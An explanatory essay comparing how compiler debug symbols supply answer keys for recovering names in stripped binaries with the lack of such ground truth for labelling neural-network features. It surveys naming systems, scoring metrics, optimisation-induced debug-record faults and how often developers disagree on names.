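# Ground truth for testing feature labels: debug symbols in software and neural networks with known mechanisms

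## What a test of names needs: units, correspondence, words and a fair sample

Feature labelling means attaching short natural-language descriptions to the internal parts of a neural network. It is part of interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. Name recovery is an older version of the same task in software. An analyst has a program's machine code but not its source, and wants sensible names for its functions and variables. Security analysts do this when they analyse malware or look for vulnerabilities in closed-source software.

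Name recovery and feature labeling both now rely on large language models, and both need a way to tell good names from bad ones. For name recovery, anyone who has a program's source code can compile it, delete the names, run a naming tool on the result and compare its guesses with the programmer's names. Those names are the ground truth, meaning the correct answers to a test, known independently of the method being tested. Nobody wrote the internal workings of a trained language model, so no such answers exist for it. Researchers have therefore built networks, and artificial stand-ins for parts of networks, whose workings they know in advance. Whether these can provide ground truth for feature labels, as source code does for function names, depends on what a ground truth has to contain.

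### Programs without names, networks without names

A compiler translates source code into machine code, which runs on addresses and registers and doesn't need the programmer's names, comments or high-level types. *REFORGE* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026), a benchmark for naming functions, explains that compilation discards this information and that an optimising compiler also copies functions into their callers, merges identical code, reorders computations and deletes functions that nothing calls. On request, the compiler also writes debug symbols, which are records that link the machine code back to the source's names, types and lines. On Linux these use a format called DWARF, which holds each function's source name, the place of its declaration and the range of addresses it occupies. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers often delete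 these records before release to shrink the file, improve security and hide how the program works. A decompiler can turn the resulting file, called a stripped binary, back into C-like code, but with placeholders such as `v1` or `sub_401580` instead of the original names.

The smallest part of a neural network that might be given a name is the neuron, a single number that the network recomputes for each input (in a language model, for each token, which is a word or piece of a word). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the easy case of a neuron whose value is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and which shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes it. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active for several concepts with no visible connection, so researchers look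 for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that they think the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed a reason for the muddle. A network may store more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement they called superposition. In the version that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out, the activation vector *h* is a sum of feature directions *w*, each multiplied by the current value *f* of its feature:

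h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Once there are more features than that, some directions overlap, and a reading taken along one of them picks up its neighbours. If every direction has length 1, the reading for the first feature is

w₁·h = f₁ + f₂(w₁·w₂) + … + fₙ(w₁·wₙ)

The terms after f₁ are interference. For example, if three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, a second feature with value 1 lowers the reading of the first by 0.5. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at the same time.

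The usual tool for separating such features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. For an activation vector *x*, the SAE computes f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then rebuilds *x* by adding up the dictionary directions, weighted by *f*. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises the use of many latents. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE for Google's language model Gemma-2-9b that maps 3,584 numbers to 16,384 latents, and in SAEs of this sort typically fewer than 1% are active on any one input. Much of the literature calls the latents features, which assumes that each one matches something the network itself uses. The SAE's training does not guarantee this.

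### Where feature labels come from

An SAE with 16,384 latents has too many to label by hand, and a larger one can have 262,144, so language models label them. OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons got one that scored at least 0.8.

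Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a later open-source version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, emphasise the activating tokens and list their activation strengths. A language model reads the excerpts and writes down what they have in common. For example, one latent was active on phrases about circling back, retreating and regression, and was labelled as directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. At their prices, a million labels cost about $200.

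The practice has changed little since. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) describes the same routine, in which a model reads the examples that most activate a latent and writes a short description. Karne notes that researchers and auditors then consult these descriptions in public directories such as Neuronpedia. Kim and colleagues had three language models label every latent of their SAE. Three interpretability researchers reviewed the results, each giving a final verdict by hand on only about a hundred latents, and a classifier filled in the rest. This gave a rough estimate that 45 to 51% of the latents were well explained.

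The choice of excerpts can make a plausible label wrong. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples tend to be clear but too narrow to cover the weaker activations, while excerpts drawn evenly from the whole range of strengths can produce labels too broad to be informative. A label may also fit all its excerpts but fail on a kind of text that the labelling model was not shown. Karne examined a latent in Gemma-3-27B labelled "Olympic athletes". It was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian in Latin script, but inactive on the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic, although the two scripts can be converted into each other mechanically. In a late layer of that model, latents with labels about content were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases and 30.1% of Serbian versions. The second figure is an upper bound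 because Karne had picked latents that were already active on both English and Russian.

Some faults in labels show only when two latents are compared. A researcher in the study by Kim and colleagues found a latent active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", next to another active on "state". The label for the "state" latent was accurate. But the first latent seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", an exception that no one would guess from that latent's examples alone.

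Labels of this kind can also miss what a latent does, because they describe the inputs that go together with its activation. OpenAI's researchers warned that even a high-scoring explanation describes only a correlation. Paulo and colleagues report a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation when they switch it on, while the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. A labeller that reads only inputs has little chance of naming this latent correctly.

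Asking a second language model does not settle these questions, because its answer is another guess. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), for example, trained a model to explain latents and graded it against existing automatic labels. The paper attributes 43.5% of the zero scores to poor automatic labels and only about 27% to plain mistakes by the model.

### What a complete ground truth supplies

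An answer key has to establish which units need names, what each unit corresponds to in the original design, which words describe it correctly, and whether the test cases resemble the ones people care about.

A unit is whatever the tool must name, such as a function or variable in a program, or a neuron, direction or latent in a network. Listing the functions in a simple program is nearly trivial, but the list of units in a network depends on the analyst's method. An SAE with a larger dictionary yields more latents from the same activations, and it may divide one feature of the network among several of them. If it divides the feature in an odd place, as with "sta" and "state", even a perfect labeller can only describe the odd latents that result.

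The correspondence is the record of which part of the compiled program or network implements which item of the original design. DWARF's address ranges provide this record for functions. A trained network has no original design; as Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. A network trained on the moves of chess games can encode where the pieces stand, Shi and colleagues note, and the rules of chess give the true position at every move. A tester therefore knows what the network ought to represent, but not which latent should have the label "white queen on d1".

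Names are hard to score even when the programmer's original is available. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and Jin, 2026) cites research finding that two developers who name the same function independently choose the same name only 6.9% of the time. A tool that answers "calculate" where the programmer wrote "compute" has still understood the code, so debug symbols provide a correct name but usually not the only one. Neural networks pose a harder problem because some units may have no correct label in any language. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and add that it need not have any natural human description.

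A fair sample matters because testers can make the other three requirements easy to meet by choosing easy cases. Koller and Schmidt wrote the 15 small C programs in their benchmark themselves, 226 functions in all. This gave them tight control over the names and the correspondence, but they say the scores are illustrations and do not measure how models would do on production software. An analyst studying malware faces a different population of functions.

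Tests in use tend to meet some of these needs and not others. Won and colleagues show a short C function that declares one variable, `val`, a structure with the three fields `a`, `b` and `c`. Decompiling the copy with debug symbols recovers `val` as a single structure, but decompiling the stripped copy produces three unrelated variables, `local_1c`, `local_18` and `local_14`. The tester knows every original name and can work out from the memory layout that `local_18` holds what used to be `val.b`. But the units no longer match. The source has one variable where the tool must name three, so somebody has to decide whether `val`, `b` or either counts as a correct name for `local_18`.

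Image classifiers fail a different requirement, the fair sample. A network that sorts photographs into named classes has one neuron per class in its final layer, so its design already supplies the units, their correspondence and the words. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists several earlier works that test labelling methods on neurons or other units whose concept is already known, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) grades labels for final-layer neurons by their similarity to the class names. One layer further in, where the class names no longer apply, the 2026 paper instead measures agreement between label and activity, which needs no ground truth. The neurons whose concepts are known in advance are a poor sample of the rest because they hardly need labels.

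### How experimenters score a name

Exact match is the share of guessed names that equal the original. Koller and Schmidt compare names after lowercasing them and removing separators such as underscores. Word overlap splits both names into words and computes F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the guess's words that occur in the original) and recall (the share of the original's words that occur in the guess). For example, `get_file_name` scores one third against `extract_trim_name`. Some benchmarks also give credit for synonyms. Won and colleagues count "get" as a match for "extract" and give the same pair 0.8.

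Feature labels usually have no original name to compare them with, so researchers measure how well a label predicts activations. In one method, a language model reads the label and estimates the unit's activation at every token. The correlation between these estimates and the true values is called the simulation score. In the other, the model reads the label and judges which whole excerpts activate the unit (detection) or which marked tokens do (fuzzing). These judgements are scored by accuracy, and guessing earns 0.5. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) gives the exact definitions.

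## How debug symbols supply the original names

To score a guessed name, a tester needs two copies of the same program, one with the programmer's names and one without. Making the copies is routine, but matching the variables in one to those in the other is harder.

### From source code to a scored guess

The tester starts with source code that compiles without manual help. For *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types*, Chen, Lacomis and colleagues (2021) used a program that copies public C projects from GitHub, looks for their build instructions and tries to compile each project in an isolated environment. The tester must compile the code with debug information switched on, using the `-g` option in GCC and Clang, the two main open-source C compilers. The resulting file, or binary, contains both machine code and debug symbols, and serves as the answer key. The tester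 then makes a copy and runs a stripping utility on it, which deletes the debug symbols and other removable names but leaves the instructions at the same addresses.

Next, a decompiler processes both files. It turns the stripped copy into C-like code full of placeholders. For the other copy, decompilers such as Hex-Rays (commercial) and Ghidra (free) import the original names and print them in the code. The tester pairs the functions and variables of the two outputs and records the original name for each placeholder. Won and colleagues then replace the decompiler's placeholders with uniform ones, such as `VAR1` and `FUNC1`, before giving the code to a naming tool. The tool proposes a name for `VAR1`, and the tester compares it with the original.

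Uniform placeholders are a precaution, because decompilers build some of their own placeholders from addresses. *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a global variable that appears as `qword_409abc` in every function that uses it. If a model's training data includes one of these functions with the original name `message`, the model can predict `message` in another function from the placeholder alone. Xu and colleagues avoid this by putting all the functions from a binary in either the training data or the test data.

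Some testers do not have to compile anything, because Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, publishes debug symbols for many of its packages as separate downloads. Artuso, Di Luna and colleagues (*In Nomine Function*, 2019) collected 22,040 packages with any available debug symbols and extracted 87,853 distinct program files. After removing duplicates and functions without a symbol, they had about 10 million functions with known names.

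### What a debug record contains

DWARF arranges its records as a tree. The record for a function has records below it for the function's parameters and local variables, and these refer to other records that describe types. The function `bmp_create`, an example from Xu and colleagues, illustrates what each record holds. It prepares a bitmap image in memory, and its three parameters are `pb`, a pointer to a structure of type `BMP`, and the integers `w` and `h`, for width and height.

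The function's record gives its name, place of declaration, address range and return type, `int`. The record for `w` gives a name, a type and a location. The record for `pb` leads to a type record for `BMP`, which lists each field and its distance in bytes from the start of the structure: `width` at 0, `height` at 4, `stride` (the length of one row of pixels) at 8 and `pdata` (the address of the pixels) at 16.

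A decompiler cannot always infer types from the machine code. Chen and colleagues describe an array of three characters followed by an integer. The compiler inserts an unused byte between the two so that the integer starts at a suitable address. In the stripped copy, this looks the same as an array of four characters followed by an integer, but the debug record gives the array's length as three.

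A local variable is stored either on the stack, the area of memory where a running function keeps its local data, or in a register, one of the processor's few built-in storage cells. Without optimisation, a compiler such as GCC usually gives each variable one stack slot for the whole function, so the record contains only one offset. An optimising compiler keeps variables in registers where it can and reuses a register as soon as the program no longer needs its contents, so the record contains a list of locations, each with the range of instruction addresses for which it is valid.

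On 64-bit Linux, for example, `w` would arrive in the register `esi`. The source of `bmp_create` uses `w` only once, to compute the width, so the list for `w` might have a single entry covering the first few instructions. The source uses `h` twice, the second time to work out how much memory the pixels need, so `h` needs a longer range or a second location.

### Why functions are easier to match than variables

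Stripping does not change a function's starting address. The Hex-Rays placeholder for `bmp_create` is `sub_401580`, which means the function that starts at hexadecimal address 401580. The tester looks up that address in the debug symbols to find the original name. Won and colleagues also record the starting address of each function that another function calls, so the same lookup recovers the original names of both the caller and the function it calls.

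A local variable has no such permanent address. It shares its register or stack slot with other variables over time, and the decompiler has to infer from the instructions that the variable exists. The two decompiled versions may differ in more than variable names, because the decompiler uses the types in the debug symbols to improve its output. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) reports that an early method, which aligned the two versions by rules of thumb, matched only 72.8% of variable names correctly.

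Lacomis and colleagues' own method compares the instructions behind the decompiled code rather than its text. Their example is a short loop that adds up the numbers from 0 to 9. Without debug symbols, the decompiler prints a `while` loop with the variables `v1` and `v2`. With debug symbols, it prints a `for` loop with `i` and `z`. The instructions at addresses 492, 49E, 4A1 and 4A5 involve `v1` in one version and `i` in the other, so `v1` must be `i`. Only the instruction at 49E involves `v2` or `z`, so `v2` must be `z`. Because that instruction adds one variable to the other, its address is in both variables' sets, and the method has to compare whole sets to tell them apart. Two variables in a function rarely have the same set, and Lacomis and colleagues leave the few that do unnamed.

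Pal, Bajaj and colleagues, in *Len or index or count, anything but v1* (2024), remove the cause of the mismatch instead. They delete the types from the debug symbols and keep only the names, so the decompiler has no extra information it could use to restructure the code. They then decompile both this version and the fully stripped one, and label each placeholder with its original name. In their example, `a0` was originally `msg` and `v1` was `ret`.

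Won and colleagues match the decompiler's variables to their original names by memory location. For every function, they build a table with one entry per byte of the stack. An integer that occupies bytes 0 to 3 gets four entries, each containing the integer's name and type. When the decompiler breaks up a structure, as it did with `val` in their example, each fragment still covers bytes that the table assigns to the original structure. If the table listed each variable only by its starting position, only the first fragment would match.

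Some decompiled variables have no original name. If a programmer writes `return (x + 5);`, the decompiler may store the sum in a temporary variable and return that. In the dataset of Lacomis and colleagues, the median function has five variables after decompilation, and three of them have an original name. The researchers leave the others out of the score. A tool might improve the code by naming the temporary variable `sum` or make it worse by naming it `filename`, but the debug symbols contain no name to compare either one with. Chen and colleagues label such variables as fragments of something larger, and their model has to predict this label too. Pal and colleagues train their model to classify each variable as introduced by the programmer or by the decompiler.

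### The example of `bmp_create`

The next table follows `bmp_create` through the procedure. The last column contains the names proposed by GenNm, the system that Xu and colleagues built.

| Purpose | Source code | Decompiled, stripped copy | With GenNm's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the width | `pb->width = abs(w)` | `*(int *)a1 = abs32(a2)` | `*(int *)img = abs32(w)` |
| Store the height | `pb->height = abs(h)` | `*(int *)(a1 + 4) = abs32(a3)` | `*(int *)(img + 4) = abs32(h)` |
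| Report success or failure | `return pb->pdata ? 0 : -1` | `if (*(int64 *)(a1 + 16)) result = 0` | `if (*(int64 *)(img + 16)) result = 0` |

The stripped copy has lost the structure `BMP` as well as the names. Where the source has `pb->height`, the decompiled code refers to whatever is stored 4 bytes after the address in `a1`. The decompiler has also added a variable that isn't in the source, `result`, because it writes the final choice between 0 and -1 as an `if` statement.

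The matching step pairs `a1` with `pb`, `a2` with `w` and `a3` with `h`, and leaves `result` unmatched. GenNm proposes `img`, `w` and `h`, so two of its three names match exactly. Word overlap gives the same result, since `img` and `pb` share no word. The score that Xu and colleagues use also gives credit for words with similar meanings, but `img` would earn it only if their list of related words paired it with `pb`. `pb` is presumably short for "pointer to BMP". An analyst who had never seen the source might well find `img` more helpful than `pb`, but `img` is still an error according to the answer key.

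Xu and colleagues tested whether the names were useful by asking ChatGPT to summarise all three versions of the function. From the version with placeholders, it described a function that sets up some data structure with dynamically allocated memory. From GenNm's version, it described a function that initialises an image structure from a width and a height. This summary also mentioned that the function rounds the row length to a multiple of four bytes, which the summary of the placeholder version did not mention. This is a single example, but Pal and colleagues found in a user study of their own system that its names helped people to understand decompiled code correctly and in less time.

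### Naming systems since 2019

Lacomis and colleagues mention that their own earlier system recovered 12.7% of variable names exactly. They also mention DEBIN, a 2018 system that worked on machine code without a decompiler. DEBIN first predicted which registers and memory locations held variables from the source, and it recovered 63.5% of the names where that prediction was correct. The systems in the table below came later, and each used a much larger collection of programs.

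| System | What it names | Programs | Division into training and test data | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE, Lacomis and colleagues | Variables | 164,632 binaries from GitHub | By binary | 74.3% exact match |
| Artuso and colleagues | Functions | 8.9 million functions from Ubuntu | By package | F1 of 0.230 |
| DIRTY, Chen and colleagues | Variables and their types | 75,656 binaries from GitHub | By binary | 66.4% exact match for names |
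| VarBERT, Pal and colleagues | Variables | 62,650 binaries from Gentoo Linux | By function | 50.7% exact match on unoptimised code |
| GenNm, Xu and colleagues | Variables | 895,004 functions from VarBERT's dataset | By binary, without near-copies | Precision 41.2%, recall 39.3% |

The scores for variables fall from row to row although the systems improved, because the tests became harder. Many of the functions used to test DIRE and DIRTY were library functions that also occur in the training data. On functions that do not, DIRE's exact matches drop to 35.3% and DIRTY's to 36.9%. DIRE could also use function names to predict the names of the variables inside them, but an analyst with a stripped binary would not have those names. Only comparisons on the same data show progress. On DIRTY's dataset, DIRE scores 57.5% and DIRTY scores 66.4%. On unoptimised code from VarBERT's dataset, the two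 older systems score between 35% and 38%, and VarBERT scores 50.7%. When Xu and colleagues strictly separate training and test data in the same dataset, VarBERT's precision is 29.8% and GenNm's is 41.2%.

DIRE combines two networks. One reads the decompiled code as text, and the other reads its syntax tree, which represents how expressions and statements nest. For an argument of a function that opens files, the first network alone predicted `file`, the second alone predicted `fname`, and the two together predicted the original name, `filename`. DIRTY replaced this design with a Transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and dropped the syntax tree. It also predicts types, choosing among 48,888 that occur in its training data. It favors types that match the size and memory layout the decompiler reports for each variable, but doesn't automatically exclude the others, because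 the decompiler may get an array's length wrong. DIRTY recovered 75.8% of the original types.

Source code is plentiful, but much of it is hard to compile, so Pal and colleagues first trained VarBERT on 5.2 million source functions from Debian, another Linux distribution, where it could learn how programmers name things. They then trained it on decompiled code. Their dataset covers C and C++, four levels of optimisation and two decompilers, whereas the two earlier systems mainly used unoptimised C and one decompiler. On code compiled at the commonly used optimisation level O2, VarBERT recovered just over 54% of the names with either decompiler.

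VarBERT selects each name from a fixed list, so it cannot produce a name absent from its training data. Xu and colleagues found that 16% of the variables in their test set had such names. One was `ip_hdrlen`, the length of an internet packet's header, in a program that exploits a security flaw. VarBERT predicted `duk_len`, where `duk` comes from an unrelated program in its training data. GenNm builds names out of smaller pieces and can produce `ip_hdrlen` from "ip", "hdr" and "len". On variables with names absent from the training data, its precision is 22.8%, compared with 8.5% for VarBERT and 17.3% for ReSym, a 2024 system that also generates names.

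GenNm differs from its predecessors in two other ways. It goes through a program repeatedly, each time adding the names it has guessed for a function's callers and callees to the information it has about that function. It also has an extra training stage to discourage overused names. In the training data, the first argument of `memset`, a standard function that fills a block of memory, is named `buffer` more than 500 times and `packet` only 25 times, so a model trained in the ordinary way tends to answer `buffer` even in networking code. For the extra stage, Xu and colleagues collect cases where the model's answer was poor but its top 20 included a much better one, and train it to prefer the better one.

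They also tested general-purpose language models on 1,000 functions. GPT-4, given three worked examples in its prompt, reached a precision of 31.4%, compared with 42.7% for GenNm. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence of how the language models of late 2026 would do.

Research on function names has followed a similar course, but with more disagreement about how to prepare the data. Artuso and colleagues reduced every name to words from a list of 1,064. They required each word to occur in hundreds of different packages, which removes prefixes such as `gsl` that identify a library but don't describe the function. SymLM, from 2022, added information about the calling and called functions, and Xu and colleagues adapted its scoring method for variables. But scores can differ widely between datasets. Won and colleagues cite AsmDepictor, a function-naming system that had an F1 of 0.715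 on its developers' dataset but 0.05 in a comparison where a later system, SymGen, scored 0.351.

As of 2026, therefore, no table ranks all these systems. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) reviews 66 decompilation studies, covering most of the systems above, and finds no standard benchmark. Nearly half the studies had not released their code, models or data. Won and colleagues built their benchmark to fill this gap. It combines the program collections of earlier studies, compiles them for four types of processor at four levels of optimisation, and contains 29.94 million lines of decompiled code for 64-bit Intel-type processors alone.

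### What makes the answer key cheap

Nobody had to annotate these functions by hand. Chen and colleagues compiled more than 4.3 million binaries automatically but used fewer than 2% of them because they lacked the computing power to process the rest. A tester who wants more function names can download more packages. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, needed human reviewers to judge their feature labels.

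The method assumes, as Artuso and colleagues acknowledge, that programmers usually give a function a name that describes what it does. They grant that this is not always true, but consider it reasonable for large projects with experienced developers and common naming conventions. If it holds, the debug symbols supply the correct words as well as the units and the correspondence between the two copies. Programmers chose those words for their own use, before any naming tool was tested on them, so the names do not favour any one tool's vocabulary.

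The test programs are also real software. Abusabha and Hwang count 37 studies that used open-source utilities and 40 that compiled with GCC, which developers also use for programs they release in stripped form. Only six studies used Microsoft's compiler, a gap that matters to anyone who analyses Windows malware. Still, the test can sometimes be run on the programs that analysts care about most. Artuso and colleagues scored their system on real Linux malware and found that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset) improved its performance there fivefold.

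Debug records contain errors, especially for optimised code, and copied functions and disputed names can distort the scores. But a tester can investigate all of these problems in the source code, which is available for every program in the test.

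## Where the debug-symbol record is missing, wrong or unfair

Debug symbols are most reliable when the compiler does not optimise, but developers optimise almost all the software they release. An optimising compiler must preserve what the program does, but it may remove, merge or duplicate the programmer's variables and functions. As a result, some of the original names match nothing in the machine code, and others match several places.

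### What optimisation does to names

Stinnett and Kell (2022), in *Testing debug info of optimised programs*, give the example of an eight-line function. It takes a number `n`, sets `x` to twice `n` and `y` to 0, and runs a loop `n` times with `i` as the counter. Each pass adds `x + 4 + n` to `y`, and the function returns `y` at the end. The amount added is always 3n + 4, so Clang, even at its mildest level of optimisation (O1), drops the loop and computes the result directly:

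y = (n − 1)(3n + 4) + 3n + 4

The machine code has no counter `i`. It also has no `x`, because it goes straight from n to 3n without computing 2n. It computes `y` only as the final sum, which Clang fails to record as `y`. The debug symbols also assign 6 of the function's 17 instructions to the wrong source lines. A decompiler would find one parameter and some arithmetic, although the source has four names.

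Function calls can also disappear from the record. *Debugging Debugging Information using Dynamic Call Trees* (Stinnett and Kell, 2026) compares the calls that can be reconstructed from debug symbols when optimised and unoptimised builds of the same programs are run. In the version-control system Git, the function `has_dos_drive_prefix` only returns 0, so Clang replaces the call with a 0, and the debug symbols don't record it. In the video tool FFmpeg, two calls to `frame_samples` become one.

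Inlining copies a function's code into its callers. The copied instructions can be mixed with the caller's own, so the program seems to enter and leave the function repeatedly. In one part of Git, a count based on the debug symbols gives four calls to `strbuf_avail` and three to `strbuf_grow`, but the program makes only two and one, respectively. Inlined code also has no starting address of its own, so a naming test treats it as part of the caller. A tool that names the combined code after the inlined part gets no credit, even when that part does most of the computation.

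A variable can also have several locations. *Accurate Coverage Metrics for Compiler-Generated Debugging Information* (Stinnett and Kell, 2024) describes one that starts in a register, then exists only as a calculation (the difference between two other registers, divided by four), then returns to the first register and finally moves to the stack. DWARF can express all of this. But a decompiler may show the register and the stack slot as two variables, and the tester must then decide whether the one source name is the right answer for both.

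### How much of the record is missing

A variable may be missing from the debug symbols because optimisation destroyed its value, or because the compiler failed to record a value that still existed. In *Where Did My Variable Go?*, Assaiante and Di Luna (2022) looked for the second kind of loss by formulating three expectations that a good record should meet. Comparing with an unoptimised build would not have been enough, because that build contains both kinds of variable. One expectation is that a debugger should be able to display a variable that the program passes to a function whose code is unavailable to the compiler, since the value must exist at the moment of the call.

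In 1,000 randomly generated programs, GCC's debug symbols did not meet this expectation in 282 places and Clang's in 84. The researchers reported 38 faults to the developers, who had confirmed 24 by publication. Three of the faults were in debuggers and 35 were in compilers. The table groups the compiler faults by kind and gives the likely effect of each kind on a naming test.

| Fault in the variable's record | Cases | Likely effect on a naming test |
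|---|---|---|
| No record | 4 | The original name is unavailable |
| A record without a location or value | 16 | The name is available but matches nothing |
| A location that covers too few instructions | 12 | The name matches only part of the variable's code |
| Incorrect information | 3 | The name goes unmatched or matches the wrong thing |

Some of these faults have a common cause. Many of GCC's optimisations share a routine, and one patch to it reduced the number of failures from 282 to 131.

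Random programs are unusual code, so losses in real programs matter more here. Assaiante, Di Biasio and colleagues (2026) measured how much each optimisation contributes to these losses in *Towards Threading the Needle of Debuggable Optimized Binaries*. Their forum post *Constructing Debug-Friendly Optimization Pipelines from Individual Pass Evaluation* gives results for a recent version of Clang. At O1, a debugger could stop at 64% of the source lines it could reach in the unoptimised build, and at those lines it could show 81% of the variables. At O2, which optimises more aggressively, the figures were 61% and 78%. Inlining did the most harm, mainly because it gives later optimisations more code to rearrange.

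Other measurements differ widely. According to Stinnett and Kell's 2026 paper, Assaiante and Di Luna's study found that only 15 to 25% of local variables were available on average at O2 and O3, while Stinnett and Kell's own method gave 50 to 67% for the median variable. Part of the difference comes from what counts as a complete record. An unoptimised program reserves a stack slot for a variable from the start of the function, so a comparison with that program can count the variable as missing on lines before it has a value. Stinnett and Kell's 2024 method uses the source code to find the lines where the variable has a value, then calculates the share of those lines that the debug symbols cover.

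These percentages are not error rates for naming tests. A debugger needs a variable's value at every line, but a tester needs only one reliable link between the original name and the decompiler's variable, so a variable covered on half its lines may still be easy to match.

A variable with no link to the debug symbols is a bigger problem, because the test has no original name for it and leaves it out of the score. VarBERT recovered slightly more names at optimisation level O2 than on unoptimised code, but the variables that still have a usable record at O2 may be the easier ones, so this result doesn't show that optimisation makes code easier to name.

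### Records that are wrong

*Debug Information Validation for Optimized Code* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2020) compared the values a debugger displayed for variables in optimised programs with their true values in the unoptimised versions. Developers of GCC and LLVM, the project that includes Clang, confirmed 47 faults, most of which made the debugger display something false. In one example, a program sets the variable `l` to −8 and then to −1. Clang 9 removed the variable because nothing else in the program needed it, but left −8 in the debug symbols. After the repair, the debug symbols give the name and type of `l` but no value.

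In *Who is Debugging the Debuggers?* (2020), Di Luna and colleagues extended this approach to other parts of the record, such as line numbers, which Li and colleagues had assumed to be correct. One of their checks compares the lists of functions that are active when the optimised and unoptimised programs reach a given line. Every function in the optimised program's list must also appear in the unoptimised program's list. A record can pass this check and still be wrong because, as Stinnett and Kell point out, the check accepts an empty list or a list in the wrong order.

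Compiler developers generally consider a wrong record worse than none. The same is true for a naming test, because a wrong record can cause a correct guess to be scored as an error, while a missing one only removes a variable from the test. Many of the faults that Li and colleagues found would not affect the test, because a variable can have the wrong value and still have the right name. A record does harm when it points to another variable's register, because the decompiler then prints the wrong name there. Only three of the 35 compiler faults that Assaiante and Di Luna found involved incorrect information, but they were looking for missing information, so their count is weak evidence that incorrect information is rare.

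### What testers can do about optimisation

The simplest remedy is to test at several levels of optimisation, as Won and colleagues do. Testers can also choose levels that match real releases. Li and colleagues note that GNU's standard build tools combine debug symbols with O2 by default, and that the Mac version of Firefox uses O3 with debug symbols. Such tests show whether a tool works on optimised code, but they cannot restore missing variable records.

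A tester could also set the compiler to preserve more variables. In the Clang measurements, an option that keeps variables alive for longer raised the share that a debugger could show at O1 from 81% to 88%, and made programs about 2% slower. Disabling five optimisations as well raised the share to 90%. But these settings change the machine code, so the test programs become less like the ones analysts receive.

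A test score would be more informative if testers published it with the share of source variables that never entered the test. Stinnett and Kell's analysis of the source shows which variables ought to have a record and where, so testers could use it to calculate this share. A tool that recovers half of the names in a test has recovered far fewer than half of the program's names if many were missing from the test.

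### One developer's choice of words

Even a perfect record contains only the name the programmer happened to choose. The 6.9% figure that Won and colleagues cite for agreement between two developers comes from *How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021), and it covers variables, constants and data structures as well as functions. In the experiment, 234 students and professional developers read short descriptions of programming problems and suggested names. Many of the descriptions were in Hebrew, because people who read an English description tended to reuse its words.

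For each question, the researchers took the share *p* of answers that used each name and estimated the chance that two developers would choose the same one:

P = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

Agreement was highest for a data structure that represents a maze. Of 35 people, 28 gave it the same name, which contributes 0.8² = 0.64, and the seven other names bring the total to 0.646. Agreement was lowest for a function that checks whether a credit-card customer has any benefits left, for which 41 people produced 40 different names. The formula gives 2.6% for this function, which is too high because it includes the chance of drawing the same person twice. Only one of the 820 possible pairs of people chose the same name. The median of 6.9% over 47 questions is somewhat too high for the same reason.

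Later experiments had similar results. *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) replaced key words in the descriptions with emojis and found a median of 4.9%. In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024), Alpern, Lazer and colleagues set a task closer to decompilation. They gave developers working code whose variable names had been replaced with single letters, and asked for better names. Two developers were again unlikely to choose the same name.

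Developers disagree about what a name should include as well as which words to use. In one question of Feitelson and colleagues' experiment, participants named a constant for the maximum number of benefits a customer can earn in a month. Nearly everyone included "max", but only some mentioned the month, and some called the benefits treats, gifts or bonuses. If the original name were `max_benefit_per_month`, word overlap would give `max_benefit` a score of two thirds and `max_treat` one third, although both are reasonable answers.

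People still mostly understood one another's names. For example, 98 of 100 agreed that `arrangeFilesByName` sorts a list of files. A guessed name can therefore differ completely from the original and still help an analyst.

Guesses can be hard to score fairly. GenNm's guess of `img` for `pb` in `bmp_create` can get an F1 of 0, two thirds or 1, depending on choices that can't be determined from the debug symbols. It gets 0 unless the scorer expands `pb` into "pointer" and "bitmap", expands `img` into "image", and accepts "image" as a match for "bitmap". Precision is then 1 and recall is one half, so F1 is two thirds. If the scorer also ignores "pointer" because it describes only the type, F1 rises to 1.

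Word overlap can also score wrong names too highly. In another example from Xu and colleagues, the correct name is `ip_hdr`, the header of an internet packet. Before GenNm uses the neighbouring functions, its most likely answers include `tcp_hdr` and `udp_hdr`. Those are headers of different protocols, but each would score 0.5 because it shares the word `hdr` with the correct name.

Scoring guesses by meaning removes some of these errors, but testers can't use a list of synonyms to work out what `pb` stands for in a particular function. They could use a language model to score the guess against the function's code, but the score would depend on the model's interpretation of that code. They could also collect names from several developers for each function, though this would require the human labour that debug symbols otherwise save.

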